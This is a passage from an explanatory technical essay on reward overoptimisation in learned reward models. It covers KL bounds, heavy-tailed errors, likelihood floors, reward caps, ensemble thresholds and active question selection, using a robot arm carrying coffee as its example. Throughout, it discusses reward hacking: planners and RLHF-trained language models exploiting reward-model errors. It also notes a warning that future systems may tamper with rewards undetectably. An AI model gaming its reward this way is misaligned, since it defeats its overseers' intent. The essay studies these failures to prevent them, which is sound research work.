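2. Setting h = t(e − average error) gives tG ≤ KL + t²σ²/2.
3. Dividing by a positive t gives G ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, which gives

G ≤ σ√(2·KL)

Mroueh states this inequality for the reward, but the same proof works for the error. With σ = 1, the search can gain at most 2 points from errors at 2 nats and 4 points at 8 nats. The bound can be close to the actual excess. Picking the best of 1,000 equally good detours uses about 5.9 nats, which gives a bound of 3.44 points, and the average excess for normally distributed errors was 3.24.

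The bound also limits the loss of true reward. The optimal behaviour must raise the average score by at least w × KL, or the original behaviour would have been a better solution. Errors can contribute at most σ√(2·KL) to that gain, so the change in average true reward is at least w × KL − σ√(2·KL), which is never lower than −σ²/(2w). With σ = 1 and w = 1, the average true reward can fall by at most half a point.

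This is a strong guarantee because it doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true reward. But it covers only the average, so individual outputs can be much worse. Engineers also need to know σ, but they can't measure the errors without the true reward.

### When the errors have heavy tails

The bound fails if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high learned reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

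Their construction makes rare outputs with enormous errors slightly less rare. Suppose the original chance of an error above t is 1/t³, and a new policy raises it to 10/t:

| Errors above | Original chance | New chance | Increase in average error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | about 15 | 0.02 |

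The gain stays the same while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If errors are normally distributed with σ = 1, raising the chance of errors above 100 to 10% would require a divergence of about 500 nats, because such errors are almost impossible to begin with.

If the true reward has light tails, a policy with so little divergence from the original has nearly the same average true reward, so the training has done little good or harm. The danger is greater if rare outcomes can be extremely bad. A 0.1% chance of the arm scalding someone is serious even if the other 99.9% of its behaviour is unchanged.

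Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion weights, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal, but its scores for random strings of text were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for high-scoring strings. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the language model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This suggests light tails, although the search covered a tiny share of possible texts and the study measured rewards, not their errors.

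Light tails don't guarantee that more search helps, either. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward is unbounded and independent of the error, and both have light tails. They think dependence between the true reward and the error explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall. In one of their examples, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and only options with a true reward between −1 and 1 have errors, with standard deviation 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large positive errors, so the average true reward of the selected options falls back to zero as the selection gets stricter.

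Bounding the reward is one way to rule out heavy tails. Mehta and Losey's networks already do this, since a fifty-state trajectory can score only between −50 and 50. For language models, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the raw score with the predicted probability that a person would prefer the answer to a reference answer. An answer that scores 3 points above the reference then gets a reward of 0.95, and one that scores 6 points above gets 0.998, so raising the score further gains little. The paper attributes its method's stability to this bound. Bounding can also create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program that, if its designer clipped its reward, would ignore the difference between large and enormous losses.

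### Why a single plan needs a likelihood floor

A KL limit doesn't work for a planner like Mehta and Losey's, which outputs one exact trajectory. In a continuous space, a distribution fitted to the owner's demonstrations gives every exact trajectory a probability of zero. The planner gives its chosen trajectory a probability of 1, so the KL divergence is infinite and no plan would satisfy the limit, not even an exact copy of a demonstration.

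Adding random noise to the plan makes the divergence finite but not very useful. Suppose the cup's sideways position varies between demonstrations with a standard deviation of 5 cm, independently in each of ten states. If the robot follows the average demonstrated path with 1 mm of noise, the divergence is still about 34 nats. Most of that comes from the robot being more precise than the owner, which is harmless.

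A likelihood floor avoids this by using the probability density, which is positive even where the probability of an exact trajectory is zero. The planner accepts a trajectory x only if

log p(x) ≥ floor

where p is a density fitted to known behaviour. In the example, the log density relative to the average path is

−(sum of squared distances from the average path, in cm²)/50

The demonstrations average −5 on this measure because they also vary around the average path. A floor of about −9.2 would accept 95% of trajectories from the fitted distribution. A plan could then be up to 6.8 cm from the average path in every state, or up to 21 cm away in only one. A plan that strays 30 cm to pass over the laptop in two states gets −36, so the planner rejects it however highly the networks score it. ReQueST, a method for choosing what to ask people, also includes a likelihood term.

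The σ√(2·KL) bound doesn't apply to the density floor. The planner can still pick the trajectory with the largest error among those the floor accepts, so the networks have to be reasonably accurate on those trajectories. The density can also be wrong. With only two demonstrations, as in Mehta and Losey's user study, the designer would largely have to guess how much the owner's behaviour varies. A floor that is too strict also rejects a good route around the other side of the laptop.

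### Capping the reward where it stops being useful

Engineers can limit how much reward the search may collect instead of limiting the behaviour. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tested this on GPT-2, a small language model that had to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. An evaluation score combining six other automatic measures of text quality and diversity stood in for the true reward.

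When the researchers optimised either reward alone, the evaluation score rose to a turning point, which they call a proxy point, and then fell. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points, and using that pair worked better.

The researchers then compared several ways to use these points. The most direct was to maximise both rewards while keeping each below its cap. This kept the rewards in range but did worse than the two best methods, probably because training was unstable. The best method brought each reward to its proxy point and otherwise kept the language model as close as possible to its original behaviour. It also remained more stable than ordinary reinforcement learning when both were trained for three times as long.

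The targets had to be fairly accurate. Lowering them by 10% made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off sooner. With targets 10% higher, the model optimised the rewards past the point where they were useful, and the final score was also lower.

Finding the targets required repeated access to the evaluation score, so a real owner would need many more judgements. Moskovitz and colleagues also chose the evaluation score so that the two rewards could be overoptimised, not to model human preferences, so their results show that well-placed targets can prevent a known decline, but not that people would prefer the resulting conversations. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the approach to a single learned reward model by locating the turning point in several training runs and using the most conservative one. Early stopping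 is a simpler related method that, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, uses warning signs to halt training before overoptimisation sets in.

A robot could use a similar cap without knowing where the true reward starts to fall. In an earlier example, the owner's detour scored 3 and a path across the unexplored far side of the table scored 4. If the planner counts any score above 3 as 3, the two paths tie, and it can choose the one closer to the demonstrations. However, the robot then gives up improvements on what the owner showed it, unless the owner confirms that they are real.

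### Requiring every ensemble member to approve

A designer can also set a minimum score and accept a plan only if every member of the ensemble scores it at least that high:

R₁(x) ≥ b₁, R₂(x) ≥ b₂, R₃(x) ≥ b₃

Suppose every ensemble member must give a plan a score of at least 3. A plan with scores (9, 8, 1) fails. Plans with scores (5, 5, 5) and (7, 6, 4) both pass, and a planner that then maximises the mean picks (7, 6, 4). The lowest-member rule would pick (5, 5, 5), because it maximises the lowest score even when all the scores are acceptable.

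Each network has its own zero point, so the designer should set each network's minimum relative to that network's score for the owner's trajectory, for example no more than 1 point below it.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies a similar problem for language models, with a KL penalty and minimum requirements on several learned rewards. Those rewards represent different and possibly conflicting human aims, whereas the members of an ensemble are different guesses about the same aim. The same mathematics applies to ensembles, but there seems to be no direct evidence on how well setting a threshold for each member works for a robot arm. Such thresholds can't detect an error that all members share.

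The thresholds should apply to each plan, not to an average over many. A policy that earns 6 points half the time and 0 the other half meets an average requirement of 3, even though the plans that earn 0 can spill coffee on the owner's laptop.

### What if no plan qualifies?

Strict constraints can rule out every plan. When Moskovitz and colleagues searched automatically for targets, the search sometimes produced combinations that the language model couldn't reach. They therefore started the search near the original model's scores and limited each attempt to an eighth of the training time. If the model hadn't reached the targets by then, they evaluated it as it was.

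This is reasonable for text in an experiment, but a robot shouldn't carry out whatever trajectory the solver stopped at. It should first search again from other initial guesses, including the owner's demonstration, because the solver may have missed a plan that meets the constraints. If this fails, the robot can leave the cup where it is and tell the owner which constraint prevented the task. The owner may decide to relax a threshold on the learned reward, but the robot should never relax a physical safety limit to complete a task.

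The robot should do all this before it moves, because stopping halfway may not be safe if the cup is above the laptop. Setting the thresholds relative to the owner's trajectory also helps, because that trajectory then meets them by construction if the start, the goal and the objects haven't changed. If the trajectory also respects the physical limits, at least one plan qualifies.

### Learning the constraints from people

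Designers don't have to write every constraint themselves. Lindner (2023), in the ETH Zurich dissertation *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that constraints often describe what people want more naturally than extra reward terms do. For example, a driver usually wants to arrive quickly while driving safely, and doesn't want to trade a little safety for every minute saved.

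This is also why constraints may transfer better to new tasks. Suppose the owner always takes a detour that loses 1 point for the extra time. A penalty of 2 points for passing over the laptop explains this, and so does a rule against passing over it. If the table is rearranged so that the detour loses 3 points, a planner with the penalty goes over the laptop, while a planner with the rule still takes the detour. The rule transfers worse if the owner was in fact making a trade-off, or if the laptop is now closed and the owner no longer minds.

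Lindner develops methods that learn constraints from demonstrations and from feedback about whether trajectories are safe. The demonstration method doesn't need to know what reward each demonstrator was pursuing. It builds a convex set of safe behaviour, which includes every weighted average of the demonstrated feature values. Suppose the hidden constraint limits the time the cup spends near the laptop. If demonstrations with 1 second and 3 seconds are both safe, 2 seconds must be safe too. The method averages feature values, not paths, because the average of a detour on the left and a detour on the right goes straight over the laptop. It depends on having the right features.

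Researchers have used learned constraints on language models too. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a cost model separately from the reward model and uses a multiplier to keep the average cost within a limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) varied such a limit and found that loosening it made answers more helpful but less harmless. However, it also used learned reward and cost models to measure helpfulness and harmlessness, so the results can't show whether the language model was exploiting errors in those models.

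A planner can exploit a learned constraint just as it exploits a learned reward. If the owner wants the cup at least 15 cm from the laptop but the robot has learned a minimum of 12 cm, the planner will often choose exactly 12 cm because that path is shorter. The designer can add a safety margin, or train several constraint models and require all of them to accept the plan.

### Can caution backfire?

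In Coste and colleagues' experiments, combining a small KL penalty with a pessimistic score eliminated overoptimisation. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution at an earlier stage can have the opposite effect. They trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on a fixed set of comparisons, using three settings for how strongly to keep it close to its original behaviour. They then used reinforcement learning to optimise each version against the average score of three reward models. The true reward was the share of school mathematics problems the model answered correctly.

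To measure exploitation, they divided the learned and true rewards by their respective starting values, subtracted the true reward from the learned one, and added up the positive differences over training.

| Weight on staying close in the first stage | Total positive gap | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

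The most cautious version had by far the largest total, but this is weak evidence that caution was the cause. The experiment has only three settings and no error bars, and three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The weight on staying close during reinforcement learning also increased with the weight in the first stage, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of caution in the first stage.

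The measure is also doubtful. For the least cautious version, the gap sometimes fell as low as −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero could produce such a number, because the formula would then divide by only the tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. By the paper's definition, a negative gap means that the true reward grew more than the learned one, relative to where they started. The total ignores periods when the gap is negative, so it may leave out the least cautious version's largest improvements.

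Sahoo and colleagues' measurements mostly don't support their suggestion that caution makes a model's answers less varied and so pushes them away from the reward models' training data. The answers were about equally varied in all three versions, and the most cautious version's answers were slightly closer to the training data. Disagreement among the reward models did rise modestly with caution.

The experiment also provides little evidence about constraints on the search itself. The second stage penalised departure from each newly trained version, not from the original language model, and all three versions could still move as long as the learned reward outweighed the penalty. A likelihood floor for the robot arm, by contrast, applies to every plan the robot considers. The result justifies testing whether a cautious starting point stays safe under further optimisation, but not letting the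 planner stray further from the owner's demonstrations.

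## How can disagreement decide what to ask the human next?

Pessimistic scores and constraints keep the robot away from behaviour its reward models disagree about, but they don't settle the disagreement. The robot can settle some of it by showing the owner two paths and asking which is better. Each answer takes the owner's time, so the robot should pick questions that teach it a lot, an approach researchers call active learning.

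### How much can one answer teach?

Mehta and Losey have the robot ask the question with the highest expected information gain. The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a reward model predicts that the owner will choose the first path with probability p, the entropy of that prediction is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the predicted answer is 1 bit at p = 0.5, where the answer is completely unpredictable, and 0.13 bits at p = 0.982. It approaches zero as the prediction becomes certain.

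Let pᵢ be the prediction of ensemble member i and p̄ the average of all the predictions. The information gain is the average over the members of

pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / p̄) + (1 − pᵢ) log₂((1 − pᵢ) / (1 − p̄))

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so this splits into two parts. The terms with log₂ pᵢ and log₂(1 − pᵢ) average to minus the members' average entropy. The terms with log₂ p̄ and log₂(1 − p̄) average to the entropy of the average prediction. Therefore

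gain = H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ)

The first term is the robot's total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the robot knew which member was right.

| Members' predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.982, 0.5, 0.018 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.982, 0.982, 0.018 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
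| 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |
| 0.982, 0.982, 0.982 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |

In the first row, the robot starts with the three pairs of weights that fit the same demonstrations and asks the owner to choose between a low path over the laptop and a high path around it. Bayes' rule gives the same gain as the one in the table. Before the question, each pair has probability 1/3, so the entropy is 1.585 bits. If the owner picks the low path, the probabilities become 0.655, 0.333 and 0.012, and the entropy falls to 1.005 bits. The gain is therefore 0.58 bits, and by symmetry it is the same if the owner picks the high path.

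Mehta and Losey's robot retrains all three networks on the human's answer instead of reweighting them, so the formula only estimates how much they will learn.

### Why the rule looks for confident contradictions

The gain is high when each member makes a confident prediction but the members contradict each other, which leaves the average prediction uncertain. Whichever member is right, the owner should have a clear preference, so the answer will rule out at least one member. If every member predicts 0.5, the answer gives no evidence for one member over another, so the gain is zero.

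*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) compares information gain with a simpler disagreement score based on votes, v(1 − v), where v is the share of members that favour the first path. This score is 0.22 for both the third and fourth rows of the table, although the information gain is about 3,000 times as large for the third. With only three members, the score is always either 0 or 0.22, so it can't rank the questions they disagree on.

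Information gain loses this advantage if the networks are overconfident. Mehta and Losey's networks can score two fifty-state trajectories up to 100 points apart, and a gap of 10 is enough to give a probability above 0.9999 that the human prefers the higher-scoring one. If all three networks give probabilities this extreme, every question that splits them has a gain of about 0.92 bits, and the rule is equivalent to counting votes.

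### Five hundred simulated people

Mehta and Losey tested the rule in the experiment where 500 simulated people each gave one demonstration and ten rankings. Each person's true reward combined the robot's distances to a bowl, the table and a ball, with random weights. The robot took its questions from a prepared set of 1,000 trajectories. The researchers made each pair by picking a random goal and generating two noisy paths to it.

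After the ten rankings, regret was significantly lower when the robot chose questions by information gain than when it chose them at random. Both versions did significantly better than a robot that learned only from the demonstration. With 500 simulated people, even a small difference can be significant, so significance alone doesn't show that the benefit was large. The simulated people also roughly followed the choice rule that the gain formula assumes.

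The competing feature-based method, DemPref, also chose its questions actively, but when a feature was missing, its regret rose as it received more answers. Choosing questions well therefore doesn't help if the reward model can't represent the reason for the human's answer.

### When is an answer worth having?

Information about the reward is useful only if it could change what the robot does. Suppose the robot must choose between the low path over the laptop and the high path around it. Averaged over the three pairs of weights, each path has an expected reward of 2 points. If the robot asks and the owner picks the low path, that path's expected reward rises to 3.29, so the question is worth about 1.29 points.

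Suppose the robot can also take a low path around the laptop. All three pairs of weights give this path 4 points, and neither of the other two paths scores higher under any of them. The question still has a gain of 0.58 bits, but it doesn't help with this task because the robot will take the third path whatever the owner answers. The answer could help later if somebody blocks that path.

Lindner argues that questions should help the robot find a good policy rather than make the reward model equally accurate everywhere. He reports that his method based on this principle, Information Directed Reward Learning, significantly outperformed earlier methods in simulated driving and robot-control tasks.

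In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) also have the robot decide whether to ask. Their robot starts with value estimates for many possible tasks and keeps a probability for each task. While it works, it can ask a person which of two actions to take next. It estimates how much the answer to each possible question would improve its decision, and asks the best question only if that improvement exceeds a set threshold.

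In simulated highway driving, this method got a higher average score with fewer questions than asking at random times or asking whenever the robot was uncertain. Participants in a user study also preferred its questions and its driving. But the calculation assumes that the person's aim resembles one of the tasks the robot already knows, and it doesn't account for the robot being able to ask again later.

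### Inventing the questions

A robot that takes its questions from a prepared set can't ask about behaviour outside that set, which may include the plans that exploit its reward. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, which creates its own questions by searching for trajectories in a model of the environment. It works as follows:

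1. Record behaviour without any human feedback and train a model that predicts what each action leads to and how likely a trajectory is.
2. Search for hypothetical trajectories that would make useful questions.
3. Ask a person to label every step of those trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train an ensemble of four networks to predict the labels, and repeat from step 2 until the person is satisfied.
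5. Plan with the learned reward, replanning at every step.

Each label has a fixed reward, such as 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. The reward of a step is the average of these numbers, weighted by the predicted probabilities of the labels.

In step 2, the program creates four kinds of trajectory:

| The trajectory maximises | What the person's labels can reveal |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among the networks | Which network is right where the data leave the label open |
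| Predicted reward | Behaviour that scores high by mistake |
| The negative of predicted reward | Whether the networks recognise unsafe behaviour |
| Distance from the trajectories already labelled | What people think of unfamiliar behaviour |

ReQueST measures disagreement as the average KL divergence of each network's prediction from the ensemble's average. This is mathematically the same as the information gain above, but with three possible labels instead of two choices.

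The second kind of trajectory comes from the same search that would otherwise exploit the reward. If the networks wrongly give a high score to a path over the owner's papers, the search will probably find that path, and the owner will see it on a screen before the arm moves. The owner can also use these trajectories to judge when the reward model is ready. Labelling should continue if the highest-scoring behaviour looks bad, or if the networks disagree about cases that a person finds easy.

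### A trap that the robot never visited

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a square map with a goal towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. During training, the robot started in the lower left corner, so it had little reason to go near the trap. In the test, it started in the upper right corner and had to get around the trap to reach the goal.

A few demonstrations showed neutral positions on the way to the goal and good ones inside it. The networks wrongly learned that moving further up and to the right was always good, so the first reward-maximising questions were about the upper right corner. The simulated user labelled those positions neutral, which corrected the mistake. Later reward-maximising questions clustered inside the goal, while questions chosen by disagreement clustered around the edges of the goal and the trap.

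The final reward model identified every unsafe position in the test data, and the robot never entered the trap. Two comparison methods used questions only about real movements from the training start, chosen either at random or for their high predicted reward. Their reward models identified none of the unsafe positions, and their robots failed 75% of the time.

The researchers designed the map so that ordinary exploration would miss the trap, so the result shows what ReQueST can do but not how much it helps in general. When the test used the same starting position as training, ReQueST matched the comparison methods or did worse. In another test, a method that used questions about random positions anywhere on the map also learned the task, but more slowly. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking the human about places the robot hasn't visited.

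No single kind of question worked best on every task. Leaving out disagreement questions hurt performance on the map and on a task with handwritten digits. In a car-racing game, leaving out the low-reward questions hurt most, because unsafe situations were otherwise rare in the data.

### Realistic or informative?

The most informative trajectory may make no sense to a person. A search for disagreement could produce an arm that jumps across the table or a cup that floats beside the hand. ReQueST therefore maximises

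usefulness of the trajectory + λ × log(probability of the trajectory)

With λ = 0, the program looks only for useful trajectories. A larger λ favours trajectories that the model of the environment considers likely.

The best value of λ depended on the task. On the map, the robot had to ask about positions it couldn't have reached in one move, so λ = 0 was necessary. An intermediate value worked best for the digits, where the training images showed only 5 to 9 and the test images showed 0 to 4. In the car-racing game, allowing only trajectories that were possible under the model worked best. Training and test conditions were the same, so there was less need to ask about unusual situations.

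All the users in these tests were programs, so the results don't show how well people would answer the odder questions. For a robot arm, the planner's limits on joints and speed can also apply to the questions, which would rule out any that show the arm jumping across the table.

### A follow-up with real people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. A simulated agent that saw its surroundings through a camera had to collect up to three apples. In one version of the task, it could fall off the edge of the arena.

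Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena, and their recordings trained a model that predicts future camera images. One contractor then spent 10 hours judging imagined clips by drawing a curve that showed how good each moment was. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the other 200 came from searches for the highest or lowest predicted reward.

The resulting agent ate two apples per attempt on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off the edge in about half its attempts. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward learned to eat all three apples, but fell more than 900 times first. ReQueST led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls during training, all caused by contractors' mistakes as they explored.

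In another version, an ordinary agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks, and the agent learned to push them apart instead of collecting apples. Only the ReQueST agents did the task.

These results show that people can judge imagined behaviour well enough to train a useful reward. They are weaker evidence about how to choose questions, because Rahtz and colleagues didn't use disagreement and didn't compare their searched clips with the same number of random ones. Performance also levelled off after about 250 clips, half the size of the initial random batch.

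The researchers' image model was not accurate enough to test the finished agent over a whole attempt, so nobody could confirm in advance that the agent was safe. They also point out that some dangers come without warning. If a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, there are almost no intermediate states between a safe grip and a broken cup. They suggest recording similar accidents with plastic cups, in the hope that the model's predictions carry over to porcelain.

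### How much do chosen questions help?

Christiano and colleagues were less successful at choosing questions by disagreement. Their program generated ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which three reward networks' predictions varied most. When they chose pairs at random instead, performance improved in some tasks. They call their measure a crude approximation and say it would be better to estimate the value of the information each answer would provide. The comparison used simulated answers, and each task had three to five runs, so few that chance may explain some of the differences.

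Keeping the questions up to date with the agent's behaviour mattered more. When all the questions came from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same rally went on indefinitely. Random questions about current behaviour can reveal a problem like this that even well-chosen questions about old behaviour may miss.

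Gleave and Irving (2022) tried active learning on reward models for text and found that using an ensemble to choose questions did no better than choosing them at random. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors. They suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model.

Results on simulated robots are more encouraging. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used disagreement in all its experiments because it reliably led to the best policies among the selection methods from an earlier comparison. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested a simulated running robot and varied the number of random questions asked before switching to chosen ones. Disagreement beat random selection with 25, 50 and 100 initial answers, and its advantage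 was largest with 50. The paper suggests that 25 answers were too few to train a useful ensemble and that 100 were nearly enough to learn the reward without choosing questions.

This could be a problem for an owner who gives only two rankings. Mehta and Losey's robot benefited from chosen questions after a single demonstration, perhaps because the networks had already trained on many comparisons made from the deformed copies of that demonstration.

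In *LEMUR* (2026), the amount of behaviour each question covered made a much bigger difference than the rule for selecting questions. The paper compared random pairs of clips with the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. Choosing uncertain pairs helped modestly, but random pairs achieved most of the possible gain. The method ranked pairs by entropy, which can also be high when the owner has no preference, so ranking them by information gain might have worked better.

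Christiano and colleagues likewise found that the reward model learned more per question from longer clips, though less per frame. For the cup, this favours showing whole paths over short snippets, as long as the owner can still tell what made one path better.

Choosing questions by disagreement may help simply because those questions are harder. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a way to check this for language models by comparing three sets of prompts. The first set contains prompts on which several automated judges disagree, the second contains random prompts, and the third contains prompts with average scores similar to the first set's but not chosen for disagreement. The paper's pilot omits the third set, so it can't yet separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of difficulty.

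### Questions about errors that everyone shares

Suppose all three networks predict with probability 0.982 that the owner will prefer a new route to their own demonstration, but the new route goes over the laptop. The information gain is zero, as in the last row of the table, so the robot will never choose this question for its information. Yet the robot would learn a lot if the owner rejected the route, because the training loss for that comparison would be −log 0.018, or about 4.0, in every network, and all three scores would have to change.

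The formula misses this error because it covers only possibilities that at least one member represents. ReQueST's reward-maximising questions don't depend on disagreement, so they can reveal it. A robot arm could do the same by always showing the human its best plan in simulation before moving, and using information gain to choose the remaining questions.

It could also show plans for situations that haven't occurred yet, such as one with the laptop moved to the other side of the simulated table. This would expose a learned reward that only favors keeping to the right. Somebody has to think of moving the laptop, though, because networks that share this error will also agree about the new layout.

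The owner also has to be able to see what is wrong. A simulation that doesn't model spilled coffee will make a bad plan look fine, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways people can't recognise. The answers must come from someone who doesn't share the error. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, the labels come from the judges' average score, so a mistake that all the judges make would go back into training.

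Because the planner searches again after every answer, the owner also needs to see each new plan before the arm carries it out.
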